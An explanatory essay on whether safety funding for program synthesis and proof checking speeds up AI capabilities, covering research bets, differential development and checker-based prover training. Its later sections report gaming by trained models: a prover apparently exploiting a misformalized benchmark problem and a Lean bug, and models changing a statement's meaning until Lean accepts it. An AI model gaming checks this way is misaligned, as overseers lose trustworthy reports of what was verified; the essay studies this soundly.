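# Capability spillover from funding program-synthesis research for AI safety

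## What is program-synthesis research, and why would anyone fund it for safety?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a statement of what they should do. It is one of the older goals of computer science, but for most of its history few people connected it with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and funders now hope that AI built from readable, checkable programs will be safer than AI built from large neural networks alone, and the funders pay for research on those grounds. But a better method for finding programs may also be a better method for building powerful AI. Capability spillover, also called a capability externality, is a gain in the general capabilities of AI systems that results from work funded for safety. If the spillover is large enough, the work reduces safety overall.

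The case for funding begins with the difficulty of understanding neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs come out right, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. The AI company Conjecture, in *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, describes such systems as more "grown" than "written". Engineers can test one on a million cases and still not know why it passed, or what it will do on the next one. With an ordinary program, they can at least read the code, find the line responsible for a mistake and change it. For some programs, they can also prove that a whole class of mistakes never happens.

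### How a program search works

*Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) defines program synthesis as automatically finding a program that implements a given specification. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. A synthesiser needs operations to build with, a way of producing candidate programs, and a test that separates good candidates from bad ones.

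Suppose a toy language has 20 operations, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For example, one sorts the list in ascending order, one reverses it, one doubles every number, one removes the negatives, and one keeps only the first three entries. A program is a sequence of these operations that the computer runs in order. The user supplies two examples of what the program should do: turn [4, 9, 1, 7] into [18, 14, 8], and turn [5, −3, 2, −8] into [10, 4].

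Program search is the part of synthesis that tests candidate programs. The crudest search tries every program of one step, then every program of two steps, and so on. At five steps, it reaches a program that removes the negative numbers, sorts the rest, reverses their order, keeps the first three and doubles them. On the first list, these steps give [4, 9, 1, 7], then [1, 4, 7, 9], [9, 7, 4, 1], [9, 7, 4] and finally [18, 14, 8]. The program also gives the correct output for the second list, so the search stops.

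If each step of a program has 20 options, there are 20^5 = 3,200,000 programs with five steps. A computer that tests a million programs a second can test them all in about three seconds. There are about ten trillion programs with ten steps, and the same computer would need nearly four months to test them. The central difficulty of the field is that the number of programs grows exponentially with their length, so testing every one soon becomes impractical.

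Now suppose that the system has already solved other tasks, and that several of the solutions contained the same three steps: sort, reverse, keep the first three. These steps pick out the three largest numbers, and the system saves them as a 21st operation. The solution to the new task then has three steps (remove the negatives, take the three largest, double), and there are 21^3 = 9,261 programs of that length, about 345 times fewer than before. Saving pieces of solved programs as new building blocks, so that later programs are shorter and easier to find, is called library learning.

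Adding an operation to the library also gives every later search one more operation to consider. For a five-step task that doesn't use the new operation, the number of candidate programs rises from 20^5 = 3,200,000 to 21^5 = 4,084,101, so a library helps only when tasks share parts. Without library learning, though, a person has to guess the useful parts in advance, and *LILO* (2023), a paper on learning such libraries, describes that hand design as painstaking work for experts.

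The saved piece also made the program easier to read. Anyone can check "remove the negatives, take the three largest, double them" at a glance, while the five-step version takes a moment's thought. The same compression step made the program clearer to people and reduced the computation needed to find it, so a funder will find it hard to pay for the clarity alone.

A neural network can also shrink the search. After training on many solved tasks, it can guess from the examples which operations are likely to matter. If it narrows the choice from 20 to five at each step, a five-step search covers 5^5 = 3,125 programs. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that combines library learning with a neural network. It puts the difficulty of search at roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program.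 Library learning cuts the depth and the network cuts the breadth. Such a system is called neurosymbolic because it joins neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes symbolic AI as rigorous but inflexible and neural AI as the reverse, which is why combining them is attractive.

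### From examples to proofs

Many programs can fit the same two examples. If the toy language had included an operation that removes every number below 2, the search would have stopped earlier, at a four-step program that removes those numbers, sorts the rest, reverses the list and doubles each number. That program fits both examples, but given [6, 5, 4, 3], it returns four numbers when the user wanted three.

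People can state what they want in looser or stricter ways. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) lists input-output pairs, demonstrations, instructions in ordinary language, rewards and formal rules, and only the last of these can settle in advance what should happen on every input. The oldest branch of the field worked with formal rules. In a review of the subject, Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, trace it to Cordell Green, who in 1969 framed the writing of a program as the proving of a theorem. The theorem has the form

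∀x ∃z R(x, z)

which reads: for every input x there is an output z that stands in the relation R to x. R is the specification. If the proof is constructive, so that it shows how to build z and not merely that some z exists, then a computer can extract the program from the proof.

A specification for sorting must require that the output contain the same items as the input and that they be in order. Without the first requirement, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification and can be proved correct. Arnania and colleagues consider the need to write specifications the main weakness of the approach, because a complete and accurate one is often as hard to write as the code, and sometimes harder. The proofs were also hard, and for complex software the supposedly automatic methods needed a great deal of human guidance.

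Large language models now write code readily, and increasingly they write proofs. These proofs are usable because they can be run through a proof checker, a small, trusted program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is also a programming language, so a program and the proof about it can be written together.

### Three research bets

Safety funding for program synthesis supports three quite different kinds of project, and an argument for funding one is often a poor argument for the others.

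The most ambitious is the library bet, which aims for general AI whose learned knowledge is all stored as a library of programs. People could read the code, run each piece separately on test cases, prove facts about the most important pieces, and replace a faulty piece without retraining the rest. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes a version of this in *Research Agenda* (2025). A process would compress a large body of data into a world model, an account of how the world works, written in symbols that people can follow. The process may use neural networks, but its output must be symbolic. Work on smaller systems gives the safety claim some support. Hunt argues in *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that symbolic world models are easier to verify than neural ones and work better alongside general planning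 methods. The second advantage is a gain in capability.

The main limit of the library bet is size. A program of ten million lines is hard to understand even if every line is plain. A machine-made library also lacks helpful names, so somebody has to work out that operation 21 means "the three largest". Even in the hopeful case, Ruthenis expects reading the finished model to be like studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. That case rests on a conjecture that the world has a layered structure, so that its shortest description would break up into steps that are each simple given the ones before. The conjecture may be true, but some short programs are baffling, and a method that rewards shortness could well produce many of them.

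The proof bet keeps the neural network but requires a proof with each program it writes. In secure program synthesis, the system must produce a program S, a security specification φ, and a machine-checked proof P that S meets φ, written P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ). The specification might be that no outsider can read the customer database, or that nobody can spend the same digital coin twice. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, requires models to produce a similar triple and contrasts this with the usual coding tests, which check a program on a finite set of inputs.

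The safety argument is that people could safely use code from an AI they do not trust. Proofs can be very hard to find but are still easy to check, and the check gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, conclude that this holds even for a superintelligent AI, because it cannot prove something false. They propose to let AI discover useful algorithms, have AI rewrite these as code that carries its own proof, and build hardware that can run nothing else. The code in use would generally not be a neural network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls verifiable program synthesis "a form of capability reduction", because an AI can turn only part of what it knows into verified code, much as a physicist could program the steering of a rocket but not the way she recognises her mother. That seems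 right about the finished program, but the model that wrote it keeps all its capabilities and must be a very strong programmer to do the job.

Models have quickly become able to write programs and prove them correct. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in proof translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but not the code that opens ZIP archives, which read a size from an untrusted file and reserved that much memory without checking the size first.

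This is the main limit of the proof bet: a proof covers only what somebody specified. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how far apart the two can drift. They recreated an earlier pipeline in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it on a set of simple coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, only 1.9% had a proof tied to a condition that the specification defined, and 94.7% stated no condition on the output whatever. The pipeline's instructions had not asked for one, so the result is mainly a warning about what the word "verified" can hide. (It is also a strict count, since a program can state a perfectly good condition of its own and still fall outside the 1.9%.)

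Their second experiment is more worrying for the bet itself. Vempaty and colleagues built a pipeline that rejects any program whose proof lacks this tie to the specification, and ran it on two sets of tasks in the programming language Rust. Of the programs that passed, 11.48% in one set and 14.82% in the other failed hidden tests. Weak specifications would produce this pattern, though a failed test does not establish that the specification was at fault. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, even when the list is [5, 3, 7].

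The tools bet is the most modest of the three. It funds proof checkers, specification languages in which people state exactly what they want, and the software around them. The safety argument is that reliable checks are useful whichever kind of AI turns out to matter, and that a good checker is small enough for experts to inspect in full. Checkers can also be compared with each other. Lean does its checking in a compact core called the kernel, and according to slides from Lean (2026), anyone may write another kernel and submit it for comparison. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. Such methods also appeal to governments. ARIA (2026), the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, describes their product as proof that a system stays within its specification.

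Tools of this kind are useful only once someone has written down the right requirement, and safety in the physical world also requires a description of that world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a scheme with three parts: a specification of safe behaviour, a world model that covers every relevant effect the system might have, and a verifier that guarantees the system meets the specification according to the world model. A checker cannot verify "The drone never enters the airport" until someone has described drones, wind and the airport in mathematics, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that description.

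Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a fault that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Independent checkers are meant to guard against such faults, and one of them, nanoda, did not share this one. But nanoda had a different bug, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean fault, showed that one proof could exploit both. These bugs were found and fixed, but the proof bet invites people to rely on a hostile author that is very good at finding such gaps.

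### The worry about spillover

The worry takes two forms. The first is that the research could speed up AI progress in general by giving everyone, including developers with little interest in safety, a better way to build capable AI. This applies most to the library bet, because people who want more powerful AI are openly making the same bet. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the laboratory Ndea in 2024. According to Y Combinator's profile *Ndea*, the laboratory first aims to merge deep learning (the training of large neural networks) with program synthesis, and its purpose is to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that could do the full range of human mental work. Ndea could end up using better program-search methods developed with a safety grant.

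Ruthenis concedes the point in *Research Agenda*, where he calls specific ideas for powerful compression algorithms "obviously dual-use" and proposes to share them only with people who understand the risk and can keep them secret. One reader replied that the agenda needs an advance in machine learning, and that others could combine the result with reinforcement learning, which trains systems to act towards goals. The reader noted that this happened with language models soon after their invention. The other two bets carry the same risk, since a checker that can tell a correct proof from a faulty one can also score a model's attempts during training.

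The other form of the worry is that self-improvement will come earlier. A self-improving system is an AI system that changes its own code, tools or training in ways that make it better at making further changes. The toy list-processor does this slightly, since each solved task can leave behind a piece that makes the next one easier, but it never alters its own search procedure, so the gains stay small. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) goes a step further. A language model proposes and refines programs, and the same model is then trained on its attempts, including the failed ones, so that it searches better in the next round. People still designed that loop and decided when to run it. But AI systems are software, and a system good enough at writing software could take over the design of the loop too, leaving people less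 time to notice and correct a mistake.

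## What does differential development ask of a funder?

Differential development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, because the order in which they arrive affects the risk. A funder who follows it has to ask how much a program-synthesis project would advance AI safety and how much it would advance AI capabilities, even when the safety case for the project is sound.

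The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in 2002, in a paper on threats to human survival. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reproduces the passage and examines it in detail. Bostrom was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and with a few technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. He considered research neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead.

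This rests on what Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls the technology completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is even roughly true, the order in which technologies arrive is most of what anyone can choose, and it can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

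Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI research in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They called it differential intellectual progress and proposed that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety should outpace work on AI capability. Their version suits a research funder better than Bostrom's, because grants pay for ideas long before anyone builds a product. It is also harder to apply, because an idea can have uses that nobody foresaw when funding it.

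*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the principle into advice for governments and philanthropic funders. It takes climate policy as its model, where advancing low-emission technologies early reduces the harm from older ones. It offers this approach as one lens among others. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name. The forum summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, defines four kinds of technology, each with a rough match in program-synthesis research.

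| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | Closest match in program synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power | A search method that makes every developer's AI stronger |
| Safety | Reduces harm by modifying the risky technology | Carbon capture at a power station | The proof bet: an AI system may release only code that carries a proof |
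| Defensive | Reduces harm but leaves the risky technology as it is | A vaccine against an engineered virus | The tools bet: hospitals check their software so that AI-assisted attackers find fewer gaps |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits at less risk | Solar power | The library bet: general AI made of readable programs |

One result can belong in several rows, as with a proof checker that both protects a hospital's software and helps to train AI models.

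### The substitute test

The library bet has the hardest condition to meet, because a substitute protects people only if it displaces the riskier technology. Suppose a country gets 100 units of energy from coal and adds 30 units from solar. Emissions fall if coal use drops to 70 units, but they stay the same if people use all 130.

With AI, a failed substitute could leave the world worse off, because program-based AI would carry some danger of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world uses 100 units of neural AI with a risk of 1 each, and that 40 units of program-based AI arrive with a risk of 0.2 each, adding 8 to the total. If they displace 40 units of neural AI, total risk falls from 100 to 60 + 8 = 68. If they displace only five units, it rises to 95 + 8 = 103. They must displace more than eight units to reduce total risk. If the developers of neural AI also borrow the new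 search methods, and each remaining unit becomes 5% more dangerous, that threshold rises to a little over 12 units.

This sum overstates the substitute's benefit in one respect. Emissions add up, so replacing half the coal brings about half the benefit of replacing all of it. With the worst AI risks, one developer who keeps building the dangerous kind may be enough to cause a disaster, so a substitute that wins 90% of the market could leave much of the danger in place.

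Developers also need a reason to switch from large neural networks. Solar power needed decades of support while it was too expensive to compete, and Sandberg reports that the price of panels fell by 20% with every doubling of total shipments. He also lists the advantages of arriving first, including investment, technical standards, and users who attract more users. Large neural networks now have all of these advantages, so developers are unlikely to give up the networks for less capable systems unless governments force them to.

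A program-based AI good enough to displace neural networks would be a large advance in AI capability. A funder who defends the library bet as a way to replace neural networks therefore cannot dismiss the spillover by arguing that the method will never compete with them.

The two kinds of AI may also merge, as they did in DreamCoder. A library of programs may help a neural network a good deal, whereas solar panels do not make a coal plant burn better. Economists call a product that makes another more useful a complement, and when a complement gets cheaper, people usually use more of both. So supporters have to show both that program-based AI is safer than neural AI of the same ability and that developers would adopt it as a replacement for neural networks rather than as a component of them. Hunt's work on symbolic world models bears only on the first point.

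The bet on proofs has an easier condition to meet. Verified code has to displace unverified code, but a hospital can switch one program at a time and benefit from each switch without waiting for the whole industry.

### The strict rule

The strictest reading of differential development is that safety funders should not fund any work that raises general capabilities. *Safety and General Capabilities*, from Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, takes the milder position that researchers should watch for capabilities externalities and speed up safety relative to capabilities. Elsewhere, Hendrycks and his co-authors go further, advising researchers to avoid such externalities, which they think is easy in more than a dozen lines of research.

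Defenders of the strict rule accept that the balance of safety against capability is what ultimately matters, but they want a blunt rule because they distrust the people doing the weighing. A researcher who likes a project can nearly always find that its safety benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and competition between companies pushes the judgement the same way. The rule's defenders would instead measure a project's effect on capability. In image recognition, for example, training a system to withstand deliberately misleading images tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary ones, so that work is unlikely to speed up the field. If it ever became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, capability researchers would take it over and safety researchers should move on.

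A funder can also separate some mixed goals into capability and safety parts. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy, which is a capability, with honesty, which means reporting what the system itself represents as true. Program synthesis could be divided similarly. Guiding a search through millions of candidate programs is a capability, while checking that a specification means what its writer intended is much closer to pure safety work.

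A funder who applied the rule would therefore turn down most of the library bet, where the compression that makes programs readable also makes them easier to find. The funder would still support most specification research and audits of proof checkers. The proof bet is harder to classify, because a model has to be a strong programmer to produce the proofs. But the rule's defenders also need to show that the grant itself would cause the gain in capability. Companies already pay for models that write code and prove it correct, so a small grant for the same thing may change very little.

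Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe the danger as the relative progress problem. Safety work backfires if it does more to bring dangerous capabilities forward than to strengthen the safeguards against them. They identify four ways this can happen, and program synthesis is exposed to all of them:

- Safer systems are often more useful, so they earn money for the next generation and help with AI research itself. A coding model that proved its work correct would sell well to banks, and it would also be a better assistant for AI engineers.
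- Safety research can produce an insight that capability researchers pick up, such as a better way to guide a search.
- Applicants can present capability work as safety work. This is easy in program synthesis, where a proposal for faster search could go to either kind of funder with a new first page.
- Warnings about how powerful a new kind of AI could be may make people want to build it.

They also warn of a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A company could easily release such a system because it is labelled "verified", even though verification guarantees little for some programs.

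Guest and colleagues still do not advise funders to avoid such research. They doubt that accidental insights add much to AI capabilities, because so many people are already trying to improve them on purpose. They advise funders to rank projects by how much they reduce large-scale risk relative to how much they increase usefulness. The larger a funder's budget, the further down the list it would go and the more spillover it would accept. Companies already have strong reasons to make AI useful, so public money spent on usefulness may just replace theirs. This is a good argument against grants for general skill at writing code and proofs, but a weaker one against grants for specification tools whose benefits no company could keep to itself.

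### What the strict rule gives up

Some people deny that safety and capability can be separated. In a January 2023 interview, published as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive called the two "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected that view in the forum discussion of the interview. He argued that what matters is how safe AI systems are at a given level of ability, so making them smarter sooner does not help by itself. But he also rejected the strict rule, because avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would, in his view, give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defends his own work on training models from human ratings, the most disputed case of spillover.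 He argues in part that a safety community that shunned useful problems might never learn the engineering it needs.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Christiano pointed out that unreliable systems are hard to sell, so nearly any safety work that fixes a practical fault will make AI products more valuable. Defenders of the strict rule answer that commercial value is not general capability. The proof bet is a good test of this distinction. A bank may pay more for code with a proof even if the model that wrote it is no better at anything else. But if training on proofs also improves a model's general reasoning, funders can't use the distinction to defend the bet.

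Christiano expected any acceleration to be small because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up AI, and because clever ideas have mattered less to AI progress than spending on larger networks. That is reasonable for an average project, but the library bet is very unusual. According to *A note about differential technological development*, mainstream results matter less because someone else would often have the same idea within months or years. Unusual research probably won't bring powerful AI closer, but if it does, the effect may be large.

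The note also explains why a project can do more for safety than for capability and still be harmful. Suppose that making AI safe takes 25 years of sequential work, in which each idea depends on the one before, and that powerful AI is 26 years away. A project that brings powerful AI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few even if the project also contributes 900 researcher-years of safety work that many people can do in parallel. Much of the proof bet's safety work is parallel, since thousands of people can write specifications for different programs at the same time. Working out how to state mathematically that an AI system leaves people in control looks more sequential.

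The value of a delay is uncertain. *A note about differential technological development* assumes that losing two years is fatal, but those years would not matter if the sequence of discoveries were longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more modestly that one extra year before advanced AI might lower total risk, even if nobody can slow other dangerous technologies. A delay of centuries probably would not lower it, because another technology could cause a disaster in that time.

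Anyone who uses Christiano's argument to support a program-synthesis grant must therefore show that the work makes AI safer at the same level of ability, and that no project with less spillover could do the job as well. Showing only that the work also helps with safety is not enough, and Christiano did not claim that it was.

### Can anyone sort research in advance?

All these positions assume that somebody can tell protective research from dangerous research before the results are in. Nielsen doubts it. Some well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles sounded defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. The proof bet could go wrong in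 a similar way, because a laboratory that believes proofs make it safe to use code from an AI it does not trust may be more willing to build one.

Opinions about which technologies to promote also change with what people fear most. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen observes that few people today would call promoting superintelligence differential development.

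Even people whose job is to spot dangerous research can miss it. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. The military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Researchers in another country could use a theorem about program search just as easily.

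Sandberg still thinks prediction is sometimes possible. It works best where a technology acts directly on a problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies. He adds that a technical fix is more likely to succeed if people can agree on whether it has worked and if it improves an existing standard technology. A proof that a hospital's file reader never writes outside its own memory does well on all these criteria. A better general method of program search does badly, because it could be useful for almost anything.

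The more funders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will fund a harmful project. Suppose a project would do harm on balance, and each of ten funders has an independent 10% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg notes that the same effect helps protective projects, since only one funder has to see their value. A funder who can't tell whether a project is harmful or protective should at least find out why the others turned it down. Nielsen recommends independent evaluations from varied sources, repeated as the technology develops.

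### Speeding up some capabilities on purpose

The research organisation Forethought applies the principle to different capabilities within AI. Its work-in-progress note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that governments restrict only the most dangerous AI capabilities and speed up the most helpful ones, such as forecasting, policy advice and help with negotiating treaties. Governments could pay for the helpful ones with grants, prizes or promises to buy the results. Forethought thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more danger from the risky capabilities to get more of the helpful ones.

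Verified code is not on Forethought's list, but Forethought's reasoning extends to it fairly naturally. AI that can prove software secure would help hospitals and power companies withstand attacks by other AI. But Forethought most wants to restrict AI's ability to do AI research and development, because AI that could do all of it might make further progress extremely fast. Program synthesis is very close to that ability, since AI systems are software.

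Forethought concedes that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do what the rules prohibit, and one reader asked how anyone would draw a clear line around AI research. For program synthesis, that line would have to separate some programming skills from others. Anyone who wants to speed up the development of verified code for Forethought's reasons needs evidence that training a model to prove facts about file readers and payment systems makes it little or no better at machine-learning engineering.

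## Do proof checkers and verified-code tools also train stronger models?

Developers already use proof checkers to train models that are better at formal reasoning, meaning reasoning written so that a machine can check every step. The size of the spillover depends on how much that improvement carries over to other tasks.

### How a verdict becomes training

A developer trains a language model by giving it a statement to prove, or a program to write and prove correct. The model makes many attempts, and the checker accepts or rejects each attempt. The developer uses the results to adjust the model, then starts again with harder problems.

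Developers use the verdicts in two main ways. They can filter the attempts, training the next model only on the accepted ones, or they can use each verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, did both with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, and every proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

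Their method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same theorem. In simplified form, the training signal for an attempt is

A = r − r̄

where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. If four of the 32 proofs are valid, the average is 0.125, so each valid proof gets 0.875 and each invalid one gets −0.125. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like the four valid ones. If all 32 fail, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from that theorem. The same happens if all 32 succeed. Ren and colleagues therefore picked theorems that were hard for the model but within its reach.

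They also created suitable training problems by using DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, to break hard theorems into smaller claims. Nobody had to know the proofs in advance, because Lean can check a proof that no person has read. Polu and Sutskever (2020), researchers at OpenAI, chose to work on theorem proving in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* partly because checked proofs let a developer generate new training problems automatically. They also thought it very likely that "an advance in theorem proving is also an advance in reasoning more broadly". They saw this as a reason to do the work, though it is the spillover that worries a safety funder.

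### Why a checker is harder to fool than a test suite

Developers also train coding models with tests on chosen inputs. Suppose a model must write a program that identifies leap years, and the tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that answers "yes" for every year divisible by four passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900. A program that only stores the three answers also passes. Training on these tests would reward both programs. Earning a reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

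With a checker, the model must prove that for every year y, the program answers "yes" exactly when

(4 | y and 100 ∤ y) or 400 | y

where a | y means that a divides y with no remainder. Neither shortcut has such a proof. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the verification company &Truth, puts the difference in practical terms in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*: people who test and patch a program never quite know whether they have found every fault.

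The advantage disappears if the specification is weak. If it required only that every year for which the program answers "yes" be divisible by four, a program that always answers "no" would earn the full reward.

Trained models do find gaps like this. Lean users noticed that one of the 488 problems in MiniF2F, a widely used set of formal mathematics problems, had been formalized incorrectly. DeepSeek's prover had apparently used the mistake to prove the statement. In a discussion in the Lean community's online chat (Rute and Zhu, 2025), Zhu thought the model may have learned to spot and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning.

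The checking software can also have bugs. Ren and colleagues reported the unexpected finding that a small version of their prover solved 13 university competition problems that the large version had not solved. It often used an unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets. Rute (2025) found this suspicious because the same technique could trigger a bug that let invalid proofs through. He expected the correction to remove only about one solution on MiniF2F, so the headline result would hold. But part of the small version's apparent new mathematical skill may have been an ability to exploit the bug.

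*ProofGate*, an audit of published provers, separates three questions that a benchmark score combines: whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and whether the problem is empty, for instance because its assumptions contradict each other. Lean checks only the first. The second is a particular problem when a model writes both the formal statement and the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model told to translate a written proof into Lean can change the meaning until Lean accepts the result. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-written Lean code is strong evidence only after further tests. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but in many cases nobody had run those tests systematically.

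All these gaps harm safety more than they harm training. A proof of the wrong statement doesn't protect a hospital that relies on it, but producing that proof still gives a model practice at proving things, unless the statement was trivial. So a funder who pays for proofs but neglects specifications could lose much of the safety benefit and still get most of the spillover.

### What training with a checker has achieved

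Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first famous success of the loop. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how one network translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements, and a second searched for a proof or disproof of each. AlphaProof then trained on every proof that Lean verified. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

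At the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on its own variations of the problems.

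DeepSeek used the same kind of feedback to train its prover, an openly released model. It proved 61.9% of the 244 MiniF2F test problems with one attempt at each and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. On PutnamBench, drawn from a very hard competition for university students, Ren and colleagues counted 49 solutions out of 658. Other provers soon overtook it. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that a model about 80 times smaller, trained to correct itself using Lean's error messages, scored 84.6% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, against 82.4% for DeepSeek's large model. On PutnamBench, the best result rose from about 7% to 95% in roughly eight months. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that by December 2025 the company's system had solved 637 of the 672 problems then in the benchmark, at an average cost of about $54 each.

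We cannot tell from these scores how much of the progress came from the checker, because the underlying models were improving too. *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, since it tests the same model before and after training, and on programs rather than pure mathematics. The work started from a shortage of examples, because programmers write very little verified code. The largest public collection in the Dafny language had fewer than 800 files.

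Their system produces such code with three kinds of AI agent. One drafts a small program with its specification and proof, based on a theme from the description of a randomly chosen software project. Another tries to repair drafts that the verifier has rejected. The third extends programs that have passed, making them more complex. At first, the agents ran on Claude models, whose first drafts were valid only 11% of the time in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 23% in Dafny. Poesia and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B, on the successful attempts and used it in place of the Claude models.

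A worker can raise its success rate by writing only easy programs, so they also selected for variety. For each feature of a program, such as the arrangement of its loops, they computed

S = −log P

where P is the share of programs in the collection with the same feature. With logarithms to base 2, an arrangement found in half the programs scores 1, and one found in a hundredth of them scores about 6.6. Only the third of successful attempts with the rarest features went into training. As the Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026), a later post on the project, explains, this selection is what lets the open model improve itself. After five rounds, Qwen matched or beat the Claude models on all three kinds of work.

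The project produced over 100,000 verified programs. Training Qwen on them had a large effect on its performance in two tasks that use human-written programs. In one, the model adds the missing notes that a verifier needs to complete a proof. In the other, it supplies the missing proof of a lemma, a smaller fact used to prove a larger one.

| Task | Attempts allowed | Qwen before | Qwen after | Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt |
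|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add missing notes, Dafny (555 programs) | 16 | 19.5% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Add missing notes, Verus (149 programs) | 1 | 8.7% | 43.0% | 43% |
| Prove lemmas, Dafny (357 lemmas) | 1 | 4.5% | 25.5% | 61.6% |

The workers wrote their own specifications, and the selection favoured unusual programs over useful ones. The training still worked, which supports the suspicion that weak specifications do little to limit the capability gain. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and is no longer a leading model, so the project helped an open model catch up on these tasks but did not advance the frontier. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge a grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, but also support from Harvard, Amazon and Google Cloud, so the gain cannot be attributed to safety funding alone.

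The largest recent proofs came from models that were not specialised for proving. In 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of copies of a general-purpose research model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Separate software confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib.

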